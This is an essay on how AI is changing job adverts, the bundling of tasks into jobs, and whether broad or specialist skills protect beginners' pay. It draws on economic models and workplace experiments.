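Suppose an employer used to ask junior accounts clerks for bookkeeping and Excel skills, and now also asks for data analysis, AI tools and two years' experience. The job may now include analysing sales as well as keeping the books. If so, an applicant with experience of both databases and bookkeeping would have an advantage over one who has only studied and practised accounting.

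The employer may instead have raised its requirements. If AI now does the routine bookkeeping, the clerk has to know enough to correct it, and Ines would probably be the better choice. In the Kiel Institute's *AI is transforming job profiles* (2026), the economist Holger Görg reports that exposure to AI had no measurable effect on overall employment but systematically increased demand for higher qualifications. The changes described in Singapore mostly fit this explanation too.

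Employers may instead be asking for more because they can be choosier, even if the job hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues cite research by Modestino and others showing that employers raise their requirements when workers are plentiful and lower them when workers are scarce, even within the same firm and job title. This would fit the current US market, where companies are hiring few people. In Fortune (2026), Ullrich attributes rising demands for experience partly to an employer's market and asks, "why hire an entry-level person?" when somebody with several years' experience is available.

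According to Indeed figures reported by Fortune, the share of job adverts open to people with two to four years' experience fell from 46% in mid-2022 to 40% in mid-2025, while the share asking for at least five years rose from 37% to 42%. The shift mostly affected people a few years into their careers, since the share left for everyone else, including complete beginners, barely changed, from about 17% to 18%.

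A job advert can also list more skills because the employer describes the same job more carefully. In *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) studied 14 million vacancies at Chinese listed companies from 2018 to 2022. Companies that adopted AI listed more skills, partly because they specified an occupation's existing requirements more precisely.

Job adverts can help distinguish these explanations. If jobs have become broader, the tasks in the adverts should change along with the requirements, and the extra requirements should remain when applicants become scarce. Employers who are only being choosier should list the same tasks as before and reduce their requirements when applicants become scarce. Most counts of AI skills and years of experience can't separate the two explanations because they don't record tasks separately.

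### Adverts and hires

A job advert describes the person an employer hoped to hire, but the employer may hire somebody quite different, or nobody. Employers can also change the work of existing staff without advertising. Not every advert represents a separate vacancy, either. The 752.6 million adverts that Chen, Fang and colleagues collected contained only 116 million different descriptions, because employers posted the same text in several cities or months.

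Changes in the number of job adverts can give the wrong impression of beginners' chances. Hiring Lab, using a new method that classifies jobs by their responsibilities and the training they require, found that entry-level adverts fell by 6.2% between January 2025 and May 2026. *AI Raised the Hiring Bar. Here's How to Clear It* cites figures from the recruitment software company iCIMS showing that entry-level openings rose by 18% in April 2026, while entry-level hires rose by only 3%. Employers therefore made about 13% fewer hires per opening than before.

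The iCIMS figures do not show why. Some employers may have had too few suitable candidates, since applications fell by 9%, and others may have been in no hurry to fill the jobs. In the same report, 54% of candidates said that employers expect mid-level experience from entry-level hires.

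## When does AI make jobs broader, and when narrower?

In economic theory, whether AI makes jobs broader depends on how it changes two costs. An employer who puts several tasks into one job pays for skills that the worker uses only part of the time. If the employer divides the tasks instead, it pays for passing work from one person to another. AI can reduce both costs. Theory alone can't settle whether AI is making jobs broader, and job adverts don't show it yet.

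### Why employers combine tasks

In 1776, Adam Smith argued that people who repeat one operation get better at it, and that the size of the market limits how far a firm can divide its work. A factory that sells few pins can't keep one man busy all day making pin heads. Smith saw a factory with only ten workers, some of whom did two or three operations each. By this reasoning, firms need generalists until they are large enough to keep specialists busy.

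In 1992 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that coordination is often the more important limit on specialization. Specialists are better at their own tasks but have to fit their work together, so a firm stops dividing work when the added coordination would cost more than the extra skill is worth. Part of the coordination cost is the hand-off cost, which is the time lost and the errors made when one worker passes unfinished work to another.

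Both theories imply that information technology should have made jobs narrower, because it enlarges markets and makes coordination easier. Yet by the 1990s researchers were finding companies that had broadened jobs and relied more on teamwork. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) offers an explanation and cites a problem at Kodak, where separate groups designed the parts of a camera at the same time. Each group improved its own parts without telling the others, and the parts no longer fitted together.

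A company can prevent this by holding everyone to the original plan, in which case narrow jobs work well. Or it can allow improvements and give closely related parts to the same person. Better communication favours narrow jobs by helping specialists keep each other informed, but it also favours broad jobs by making it more worthwhile to let people depart from the plan.

Dessein and Santos also find that firms broaden jobs when conditions become less predictable. In their theory, the tasks stay the same and the uncertainty is about how best to do each one. Noah Smith argues that uncertainty about AI will make companies want generalists, but he means uncertainty about which tasks will still need a person, so the finding may not support his argument.

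### Idle skills and hand-offs

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) apply this trade-off to AI in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a firm has to complete a series of steps in order, and decides which steps to give to AI and where one worker's job ends and the next begins. A job's hourly wage is the sum of what the firm pays for each skill the job requires, and the firm pays that full wage whichever step the worker is doing. A professor, for example, still earns a professor's wage while wiping the board. The university could have a lower-paid worker do it, but finding that person in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

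A job therefore costs its total skill multiplied by its total hours, including any hours spent handing work on. How long a hand-off takes depends on where the work is divided. A finished design is quick to pass on, but somebody who takes over a half-finished one has to work out what the last person was doing.

Suppose a firm needs to extract last month's sales records from its database and then reconcile them with its accounts. Each task takes 4 hours and needs skill that costs 5 an hour. Karl, who can do both, would cost 10 an hour for 8 hours, or 80. Half of that pays for skill he isn't using, because he doesn't need bookkeeping while he works on the database, or knowledge of databases while he does the books.

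Two specialists would cost 20 each. But the database specialist also has to spend 6 hours explaining the records to the bookkeeper, which costs another 30. The total is 70, so the firm hires the specialists.

AI then takes over most of the bookkeeping, leaving an hour of checking that needs skill costing only 2 an hour. Karl now costs 35, which is 5 hours at 7 an hour. The specialists cost 52, which is 22 for their work plus the same 30 for the hand-off, so the firm switches to one broad job. But if AI also helps to explain the records and cuts the hand-off to 2 hours, the specialists cost 32 and the firm keeps them.

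| Situation | Idle skill in the broad job | Hand-off between narrow jobs | Total for one broad job | Total for two narrow jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 30 | 80 | 70 |
| AI does most of the bookkeeping | 13 | 30 | 35 | 52 |
| AI also shortens the hand-off | 13 | 10 | 35 | 32 |
| AI does most of the database work instead | 13 | 12 | 35 | 34 |

The broad job is cheaper whenever the hand-off costs more than the idle skill. Which task AI takes over also matters, as the last row shows. The hand-off there still takes 6 hours, but the person explaining the work now earns only 2 an hour, so it costs 12 and the firm narrowly prefers two jobs.

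A six-hour hand-off is long for four hours of work. When AI does the bookkeeping, the firm switches to a broad job only if the hand-off takes between 2.6 and 8 hours. If it takes less, the firm prefers specialists with or without AI, and if it takes more, the firm would have wanted Karl even before AI took over the bookkeeping.

A switch to broad jobs can leave fewer openings for people looking for work. The two specialists spent 14 hours on the sales records, including the hand-off, while Karl needs 5. Unless the firm finds much more for him to do, it now needs one part-time worker instead of two people.

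The example also assumes that the two skills don't overlap. Demirer and colleagues assume this to keep the mathematics simple, but acknowledge that skills overlap in practice. If somebody who understands databases can learn bookkeeping more cheaply, the combined skill might cost 8 an hour instead of 10. The broad job would then cost 64, which is less than the specialists cost, even without AI. Related fields may therefore be a better combination than distant ones, at least for an employer.

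Because AI reduces both idle skill and the time spent on hand-offs, Demirer and colleagues make no general prediction about job breadth. Predicting whether a particular job will become broader or narrower would require measuring how long each task takes, what skill it needs and how long the hand-offs last. They don't test this part of their theory because they think firms haven't had enough time to redesign jobs and retrain workers.

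Job adverts offer a little evidence of broader work. In Chinese adverts, Chen and colleagues looked for pairs of tasks that employers mentioned together increasingly often between late 2023 and early 2026. The fastest-growing pairs tended to combine technical work with coordination, documentation or compliance, which could mean that jobs are broadening. But phrases about coordinating and reporting are among the most formulaic in job adverts, and Chen and colleagues warn that employers may simply be adding more of them.

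### Jobs that are easy or hard to take apart

Coordination costs also explain why a worker may keep a task that AI can do. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs by how much it costs to separate one task from the rest. In a weakly bundled job, the employer can give one task to AI and leave the worker with a narrower job. If customers don't buy much more when the price falls, employers need less human work. In a strongly bundled job, separating the tasks costs too much, so the worker keeps the whole job and AI helps with one task.

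In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano says unpredictable demand is one of three features that make a bundle of tasks strong. A call about a simple fault may reveal a much harder problem with the customer's account, so a company can't easily send routine calls to AI and difficult ones to people. Wu studied a Chinese customer service company that had used a specialised AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that dividing the work would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes" and cost too much.

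Doing one task can make a person better at the next. For example, a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) uses the example of a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. People may be quicker to debug code they wrote themselves. If each task takes 4 hours and AI does all the writing, but debugging the unfamiliar code takes 6 hours, the programmer saves 2 hours instead of 4.

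It can also be hard to tell who contributed what. If a person signs a document that AI drafted and something goes wrong, clients and regulators want to know who is responsible. This gives the employer a reason to keep one person in charge of the whole job.

Garicano's real examples fit the theory but don't test it very well. Online booking made it easy to separate ticket sales from the rest of a travel agent's job, and US employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, which Garicano attributes to the remaining agents moving into more valuable work. But the average would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left.

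He also compares accountants with bookkeeping and accounting clerks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by 5% for accountants and fall by 6% for clerks through 2034. An accountant interprets tax law for a particular client and takes legal responsibility for the result, while a clerk's main tasks are easier to separate. The projections offer limited reassurance to a beginner like Ines, whose first tasks may look more like the clerk's.

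The Financial Times reached a similar conclusion about software, according to That AI Thing's *weekend ai reads for 2026-04-17* (2026). It considers junior developers' jobs weakly bundled because they mostly involve writing code to somebody else's specification. Beginners may therefore be at risk partly because employers have already separated out simple tasks for them.

Strong bundles don't necessarily favour generalists. Radiologists and accountants do several tasks, but they are specialists, and their knowledge of one field helps hold those tasks together. In Garicano, Li and Wu's two-task model, AI either narrows the job or leaves its boundaries unchanged. A beginner who follows Garicano's advice to "take the messy job" may do better to look for varied tasks within one field than to learn several fields.

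Better AI could weaken the strong task bundles that protect workers in messy jobs. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano argued that unbundling threatens workers more than automation itself. If coordination becomes easier, AI can take over more tasks and leave workers only a small part of the job. More people can do that part, so its pay falls.

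### How a senior job can absorb a junior one

Jobs can also become broader in a way that harms beginners. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, ranks tasks by the expertise they require and assumes a worker's pay depends on the most expert task in the job. Giving an expert easier tasks as well wastes their expensive time, but if someone else does those tasks, that person has to reconstruct what happened before.

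Gans finds that automation splits a job if the machine has a standard interface that anybody can use. If running the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the surrounding work, automation can widen the job instead. AI can also change the boundaries between jobs without automating any task, by making it easier for people to take over work that someone else started.

Suppose a junior auditor matches invoices to payments, and an audit manager reviews the results and signs the accounts. AI becomes able to do the matching, but only with directions from somebody who knows the client. The manager can give those directions, so the firm makes directing the AI part of the manager's job. The manager now covers more of the audit, and the firm no longer needs the junior.

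In this way, protecting a senior job can eliminate the junior role that used to cover the automated task. Gans shows that this can happen, but not how often. This mechanism is consistent with the contrast between young and older workers in the payroll figures. It also means that a broader job does not necessarily create an opening for a generalist who has just graduated.

Gans models a different kind of breadth from Demirer and colleagues. Demirer and colleagues assume that every additional skill raises the cost of a job, which fits a worker who combines separate fields. In Gans's model, tasks differ only in how much expertise they need, so breadth means that an expert also does easier work. This changes the result for the sales records. If pay depended only on the harder task, Karl would cost 5 an hour, or 40 in total, and no hand-off would be worth paying for before AI. Once AI had simplified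 the bookkeeping, he would cost 25, while two workers would cost 22 plus the hand-off. AI would then give the firm a small reason to split the job, whereas in the earlier calculation it gave the firm a reason to combine the tasks.

Whether beginners can enter a changed job also depends on which tasks remain. Thompson (2026), working with David Autor, argues that if AI removes a job's more expert tasks, pay falls but less expert people can do it. If AI removes the easier tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise and fewer people qualify. The checking that employers in Singapore now expect of junior staff seems closer to this second case. Garicano mentions a more hopeful possibility, in which a nurse practitioner with AI diagnostic support handles cases that once needed a doctor.

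### What is left for a gap-filler as AI improves

Noah Smith expects companies to hire generalists to do what AI does badly, but that work lasts only while AI has gaps that a person can fill more cheaply.

The gaps are closing quickly. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects for *Remote Labor Index*, including product designs, animations and data analysis. Professionals supplied the instructions and files for each project, along with their finished work. The median project had taken them 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges decided whether each AI agent's version was at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

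In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, lists that model at 41.3% and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from better tools and larger budgets, which employers can also use.

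These figures count whole projects, so they don't show how much work remains in a project that fails. As a rough estimate, suppose every project has ten equally difficult steps, AI's failures are independent, and one failed step makes the whole project fail. To complete 2.5% of projects, AI must get about 69% of steps right, which leaves about three steps per project for a person to fix. To complete 41.3%, it must get about 92% right, which leaves fewer than one. It would then take more than three and a half times as many projects to provide the same amount of gap-filling work.

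Real gaps are less regular than that. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer. AI can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but it has trouble transcribing music or testing a game as it is played. This supports Noah Smith's argument, because a company can't find the gaps by looking for the longest or most expensive tasks. Rapid progress also supports it for a while, because an employee who had learned the weaknesses of Fable 5.1 would have had to learn a different set for Fable 5.2.

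But a gap in AI's abilities doesn't always create work for a person. Demirer and colleagues show that letting AI do a step badly can save time if it does the neighbouring steps well. In one example, a person can do the middle of three steps in 6 minutes (the unit is only illustrative). AI succeeds at that step only 30% of the time, and each attempt takes 3.5 minutes to check, so using AI for that step alone would take almost 12 minutes on average.

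The step before it would take a person 25 minutes, and AI gets it right 95% of the time. AI gets the final step right 90% of the time, and each attempt takes 4 minutes to check. If AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, about 26% of attempts succeed, so the checking takes 15.6 minutes on average. If the person does the first two steps and AI does the last, the person spends 35.4 minutes on average. The firm therefore gives AI the whole sequence, including the step that the person does better.

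That only works if a mistake is visible in the final result, and often it isn't. For one architecture project, the AI model GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. Somebody had to open the 3D file and examine it to notice the problem. An automated judge estimated that GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 17.9% of projects, while human judges put the figure at 6.25%.

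Checking may therefore outlast some of the work that a gap-filler does directly, but it favours people who know the field. As AI improves, its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. If so, workers would need to know each field more deeply to remain useful, which would make it harder to fill gaps in many fields at once.

Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that better automation can raise the value of the work people still do, even as it leaves them less to do, as long as a job can't be finished without them. When AI makes the rest of a project cheap, customers may order more projects, and each one needs that human work. But the effect on pay is harder to predict once an employer can credibly threaten to automate that work as well.

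Which work AI takes over depends on more than its ability. Mazeika and colleagues' Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require human interaction or physical work, so even a perfect score would not mean that AI could replace people in them. Companies also need somebody to settle disputes between departments, persuade colleagues to share what they know and take the blame when a decision goes wrong. Garicano expects people to keep this work because AI lacks the necessary authority and accountability, but few employers would give it to somebody in their first job.

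## Do broad skills raise pay or only reduce risk?

Even if AI makes some jobs broader, the people who fill them won't necessarily earn more. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models how pay changes when AI takes over part of a job. In the model, being equally good at all of a job's tasks reduces the risk of losing pay but doesn't itself raise pay. People with such even skills avoid the losses of those who were best at the automated task, but they also miss the gains of those who were worst at it.

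### How a job's mix of tasks determines pay

Each worker in the model has a separate skill for each task. Each job gives every task a weight, which is the share of working time that the task takes up. The model predicts the logarithm of a worker's wage:

log wage = base level for the occupation + weighted average of task skills + luck

A difference of 0.1 in log wages is roughly a 10% difference in pay. Skills are on a similar scale, so a worker with a skill of 0 can still do the task but produces little per hour.

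Workers have to do every task in their job, including the ones they are bad at. Freund and Mann point out that most economists may be better at data analysis than at email, but they still have to answer their email. They also estimate that a single task takes up more than half the working time in only 2% of occupations.

When AI takes over a task, the worker's time moves to the other tasks in proportion to their weights. In an example from their 2026 slides, Freund and Mann give five tasks weights of 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. If AI takes over the first, the weights of the other four become 0, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. The second task keeps its weight of 0 because the job never included it. By the same logic, Karl's biology skills would add nothing to his pay as a bookkeeper, before or after AI.

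The effect on a worker's pay, apart from any change that affects the whole occupation, is:

change in log wage = weight of the automated task × (average skill in the remaining tasks − skill in the automated task)

### Three workers who start level

In a hypothetical office, a clerk spends a fifth of the week processing records and the rest dealing with clients. Three people could do the job, each with a log wage of 1.0, excluding luck and the base level. AI then takes over processing the records.

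| Worker | Skill with records | Skill with clients | Log wage before | Log wage after | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Records specialist | 2 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 | −22% |
| Client specialist | 0 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 | +28% |

The records specialist's log wage changes by 0.2 × (0.75 − 2) = −0.25, and the client specialist's by 0.2 × (1.25 − 0) = +0.25. The generalist is equally good at every task, so their wage doesn't depend on which task AI takes over. A beginner with an even chance of becoming either specialist would have the same average log wage as the generalist, but an average wage about 3% higher.

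The odds are different if the job has five equally important tasks and nobody knows which one AI will take over first. A specialist with a skill of 2 in one task and 0.75 in the other four also starts at 1.0. If AI takes over the specialty, which has a one in five chance of happening, the specialist's pay falls by 22%. If it takes over any other task, pay rises by 6%. Most specialists would do slightly better than the generalist, but a few would do much worse.

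If AI takes over all but one task, the specialist has a one in five chance of earning 2.7 times as much as before and a four in five chance of losing 22%. The specialist's average log wage is still 1.0, but the possible wages are much further apart. Insurance is therefore worth more to a beginner who expects AI to take over most of a job than to one who expects it to take over a single task.

### What the example leaves out

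AI also changes base pay across the whole occupation. It can raise each worker's output, but it also reduces their share of it, and customers may pay less once there is more to buy. If the net effect were +0.1, the three pay changes would be +0.1, −0.15 and +0.35. This net effect is the same for everyone in the occupation, so it can't create a premium for breadth within it.

The example also has everyone staying in the same job, but the records specialist has little reason to stay in one where records take up only a fifth of the week. In a job that is 80% records, the specialist's log wage would be 1.75, while the generalist's would be 1.0 in either job. Specialists can choose work that fits their strengths, so they often start out earning more than generalists. But if AI takes over the records everywhere, both jobs become entirely client work and the specialist's log wage falls to 0.75 in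 either.

Freund and Mann also assume that skills never change, but a records specialist who now spends all week with clients would probably get better at dealing with them. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) model both learning and moves between occupations. Learning matters especially to a 22-year-old, who has decades to recover from a bad choice.

Everyone in Freund and Mann's model has a job, whereas beginners in occupations exposed to AI have lost out mainly because employers hire fewer of them. The model is therefore no test of whether broad skills protect anyone from not being hired. The example also gives the generalist a skill of 1 in everything without counting the time it takes to learn a second field.

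### What a second field costs in depth

Anderson (2011), in *Specialists and Generalists*, models the time it takes to enter a second field. Each of two fields has K skills, and a specialist learns all K in one field. A generalist has the same amount of time but spends some of it on the second field's jargon, literature and contacts. This takes as much time as learning c skills, so the generalist learns only K − c skills across both fields.

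Each skill has a probability π of failing to solve a given problem. A specialist solves a problem with probability 1 − π^K, and a generalist with probability 1 − π^(K−c). If both can work on any problem, the specialist always does better.

Broad skills can raise pay if something keeps specialists out of the other field. For instance, they may not understand its jargon or know which problems people in that field are trying to solve. The table assumes that K is 3, c is 1, and 80% of problems are in the specialist's field.

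| Chance that a skill fails | Solved by the specialist | Solved by the generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (easy problems) | 79% | 96% |
| 0.9 (hard problems) | 22% | 19% |

Two skills are usually enough for an easy problem, so the generalist gains more from working in both fields than the specialist gains from a third skill. On hard problems, the third skill matters more. If the problems were split evenly between the fields, the generalist would do better on both kinds. But if starting a second field took as much time as learning two skills, instead of one, the specialist would still do better on the hard ones.

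Broad skills can also raise pay when a problem has two parts that call for different fields. Suppose a skill from the right field fails 20% of the time and one from the wrong field fails 90% of the time. A generalist with one skill in each field solves both parts 67% of the time, compared with 27% for a specialist with three skills in one field. However, two such specialists, each working on the part in their own field, would succeed 98% of the time. Anderson leaves out collaboration, which many employers would choose if handing off work was easy enough.

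Anderson also finds that people may choose breadth less often than would be best for an organisation. With the same K and c and hard problems, individuals specialise once more than 70% of problems are in one field. But until that share reaches about 92%, a group of ten generalists would be more likely to solve a problem than ten specialists in that field. So an organisation may value breadth without generalists benefiting, unless it pays extra to attract them.

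Generative AI could change the result in either direction. If it solves the easy problems, specialists have an advantage on those that remain. If it makes a second field quicker to learn, becoming a generalist gets easier. But if it lets specialists work on another field's problems without studying that field, generalists lose their main advantage in Anderson's model.

### Estimating skills from wages and careers

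To apply their model to real jobs, Freund and Mann needed to know how good people are at each kind of task. They grouped about 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET into 38 kinds of task, then used a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each kind. They combined these estimates with the wages and job histories of 6,033 people in a US survey that began in 1979.

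Freund and Mann explain their method with two occupations. Software engineers code, while economists code and write. Suppose somebody has worked as both, and that luck and base pay don't affect their wages. A log wage of 1.2 as an engineer implies a coding skill of 1.2. If economists spend half their time on each task and this person's log wage as an economist was 1.5, their writing skill must be 1.8. If somebody has only worked as an economist, Freund and Mann infer that their coding was probably not good enough to make engineering the better choice.

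The model's estimates of the share of people in each occupation closely match the data, with a correlation of 0.94, but the correlation for average wages by occupation is only 0.49. The model also predicts that people change occupation more often than they do, so it could overstate how easy it is to leave a shrinking job. The people in the survey were young in 1979, and today's graduates may combine skills differently.

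### Who gains and loses in the projections

In the 2026 version, Freund and Mann project what would happen if AI took over part of each kind of task. They set that part equal to the share of the detailed tasks within that kind that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as fully automatable.

Freund and Mann project that moderate exposure to AI raises workers' pay on average, while high exposure lowers it. Moderate exposure tends to leave people more time for what they do best, but when exposure is high, AI tends to take over the work that made the occupation a good choice for them. The pattern disappears if their model keeps each job's mix of tasks fixed.

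Within an occupation, individual outcomes can differ greatly from the average. In the latest projections, Freund and Mann find both the largest gains and the largest losses among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. The winners had mostly chosen their job for a part of it that AI doesn't take over, such as dealing with customers. Freund and Mann describe the losers as "trapped", because pay also falls in the other occupations they would be most likely to choose.

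The first version held the prices of each occupation's output fixed and projected that people who specialised in processing information would leave their jobs and earn less elsewhere. Whether the workers who lose out stay or leave therefore depends on the model's assumptions, but changing jobs doesn't fully protect them in either version.

Combining programming with bookkeeping gives Karl limited protection, since AI speeds up both. A field that relies on tasks AI does badly would protect him better.

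Freund and Mann also project a rising return to social skills and skilled manual work, and a falling return to analytical skills. The return to a skill is the extra pay associated with being one standard deviation better at it. Social skills are general skills, so this result is not evidence for breadth. The change would favour Ines, who runs meetings well, over Karl, who works poorly in groups. Low earners are projected to gain slightly more than high earners, who tend to have stronger analytical skills.

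The exposure ratings date from 2023, and AI can now do far more. Some occupations that were moderately exposed then may now be exposed enough for the model to project losses.

### Whether AI removes the expert part of a job

Pay also depends on how much expertise the automated task required. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) tested this using 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They counted tasks as more expert if their descriptions used rarer, more specialised words. Pay tended to fall and employment to rise where automation removed an occupation's expert tasks, and the reverse happened where it removed simpler ones.

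Two groups of clerks had routine work that was easy to computerise. Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks lost simple tasks but kept those that involved solving problems. Their average real wage rose from $13.07 an hour to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as calculating prices, and kept counting and stocking. Their average real wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

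Autor and Thompson (2026) found in *Beyond Job Displacement* that, across all the occupations they studied, a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise required was associated with an 18% rise in wages. They acknowledge that software made each accounting clerk more productive, and that employment of these clerks may have fallen simply because employers needed fewer of them.

Autor and Thompson argue that AI should raise senior engineers' pay and lower juniors', because basic coding is the simpler part of a senior engineer's work but a junior engineer's main expertise. They add that more people might then enter the field at junior level. So far, payroll records show nearly the opposite. Employment of young developers has fallen sharply, while young workers' base salaries have changed little across jobs exposed to AI. Wages may be slow to adjust, or employers may have given the junior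 work to senior engineers who use AI instead of opening it to less expert people.

Autor and Thompson's model gives little reason to expect broad skills to raise pay. If AI removes all the expertise a job requires, people who never studied the field can enter too, so a generalist has no advantage over them. If AI removes only the simpler tasks, a little knowledge of the field may no longer be enough. But the model ranks everyone on a single scale of expertise, so it can't represent somebody who is moderately good at several things.

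### When a beginner should insure and when to gamble

A beginner has to compare what specialists earn while their field is doing well with what they lose if AI takes over much of the work. Suppose a specialist earns 10% more than a generalist until that happens and 30% less afterwards. Over ten years, the specialist earns more in total only if the good period lasts more than seven and a half years. If the specialist can retrain and catch up with the generalist after two bad years, the break-even point falls to six good years.

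Those figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find for a particular field. Someone with debts and no savings should also give a large loss more weight than this simple calculation does. For that person, broad skills can be worth having even if they lower average pay.

Broad skills are also more useful as insurance to people who expect to change occupation. Silos and Smith (2015), in *Human Capital Portfolios*, used records of people's college subjects and found that those who switched occupations tended to earn more if they had studied a diverse mix, while specialisation benefited those who stayed in one occupation. *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (2026) linked diverse skills to moves into occupations less exposed to AI, and specialised skills to work in better-paid occupations.

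Betting on one field makes more sense for someone who is already unusually good at it and could afford to retrain. It also makes more sense if the field's remaining problems are hard, because deep knowledge then matters more. It makes less sense if the person's main strength is a task that AI is likely to take over soon, even if that task pays well today.

Many beginners don't yet know what they are good at. Bridet and Leighton treat the decision of when to specialise as a choice between finding that out and building skills for a particular occupation. Trying several fields can therefore help even someone who intends to specialise, though each extra year of it delays the depth a specialist needs.

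## Does AI let people do work outside their own field?

In Anderson's model, generalists lose their main advantage if AI lets specialists solve another field's problems without studying it. Experiments suggest that AI can do this for some tasks, mainly when people already know enough to judge its work. This makes a little knowledge of a second field more useful. But many more people can then offer work in that field, so employers may not pay extra for it.

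### Technical and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble

At Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, new products usually start with a small team of commercial staff and technical staff from research and development. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, researchers held one-day workshops there between May and July 2024. The 791 employees in the analysis worked on real problems from their own business units, such as ideas for new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical employee, and also randomly chose who could use a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

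Expert raters scored each proposal's quality and how technical it was, without knowing which group had written it. Among people working alone without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose market-focused ones. This difference largely disappeared among people working alone with AI. Compared with the proposals of people working alone without AI, theirs were also 0.37 standard deviations better, while those of pairs without AI were 0.24 better. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people from different departments without it.

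But a balanced proposal doesn't show that a chemist can do a marketer's job. The raters did not judge whether the commercial parts of a chemist's proposal were as good as a commercial specialist's. In many proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI, so the two groups' proposals may have become alike partly because the AI gave both groups similar text. Proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long, which may have impressed the raters.

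### Consultants doing data science

In spring 2024, for *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) work further from their own. They used three tasks that data scientists normally do: cleaning and combining sales data by writing code in Python (a programming language), completing a test of statistical understanding, and predicting the results of football matches. Each consultant attempted two of them, with 90 minutes for each. About half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, and the others used ordinary websites. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong without human help.

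The table shows how many percentage points the 487 consultants who finished were behind 44 BCG data scientists, who worked without AI.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | With ChatGPT and coding experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 5 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 20 |

With ChatGPT, the consultants' coding scores did not differ significantly from the data scientists'. Even those who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' score, according to BCG. The consultants had an advantage over complete outsiders, because consultants often clean data with other software and they knew what a correct result should look like.

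Participants with some coding experience did better on all three tasks, although the statistics task involved no coding. BCG suggests that coding teaches people to break a problem into parts they can check. But the researchers couldn't assign coding experience at random, so these participants may also have been better with numbers to begin with.

These results compare consultants who had AI with data scientists who didn't. An employer today would more likely choose between a consultant and a data scientist who both use it, and the experiment didn't measure the gap between them. The consultants also learned little they could use without ChatGPT. Afterwards, they were worse than the other group at predicting which problems GPT-4 could solve, so they might not know when to ask a specialist for help.

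### When the other field is too distant

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested how much the distance between fields matters. They asked three groups of employees at IG, a UK financial technology company, to plan and then write an article for the company's website. Web analysts did this regularly, marketing specialists did related work, and data scientists and software developers did nothing similar. The researchers randomly gave some of the employees access to IG's own AI tool.

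With AI, the marketing and technology specialists both planned articles about as well as the web analysts. The marketing specialists also wrote them about as well, but the technology specialists did not. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, explain that the technology specialists often made the AI's drafts worse. They edited them like technical documentation, cutting promotional language and calls to action. They also made articles too short to do well in search engines. One data scientist, who hadn't understood what the AI was doing, admitted to adding "random stuff to make it more 'marketing'".

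The technology specialists might have produced better work by leaving the drafts unchanged, but then IG would have had little reason to involve them.

The experiment covered only one kind of work at one company, so it provides little evidence of how far a field can be from a person's own before AI stops helping.

### Experiments with older models

The experiments at Procter & Gamble and BCG both used GPT-4, and current models are much more capable. This is a common problem. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, found that most experiments used GPT-based models and that over 70% tested simple, well-defined tasks. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a newer experiment with people similar to early-career workers, but their task was to study a technical field, so it doesn't repeat the earlier experiments.

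Better models could help outsiders do work that GPT-4 got wrong, such as the prediction task, or they could do the whole task and leave the outsider with nothing to add. A better model might not have helped the technology specialists at IG, because they would still have had to recognise a good draft.

### Programmers working in new languages

More recent evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) studied 5,346 developers who began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 2025 or January 2026. An agent can edit files, run programs and fix errors itself, while a chatbot suggests code that a person has to put in place. Quispe and Xu note that the share of problems the best AI systems solved in a test of real software work rose from about 2% in late 2023 to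 more than 70% by May 2025.

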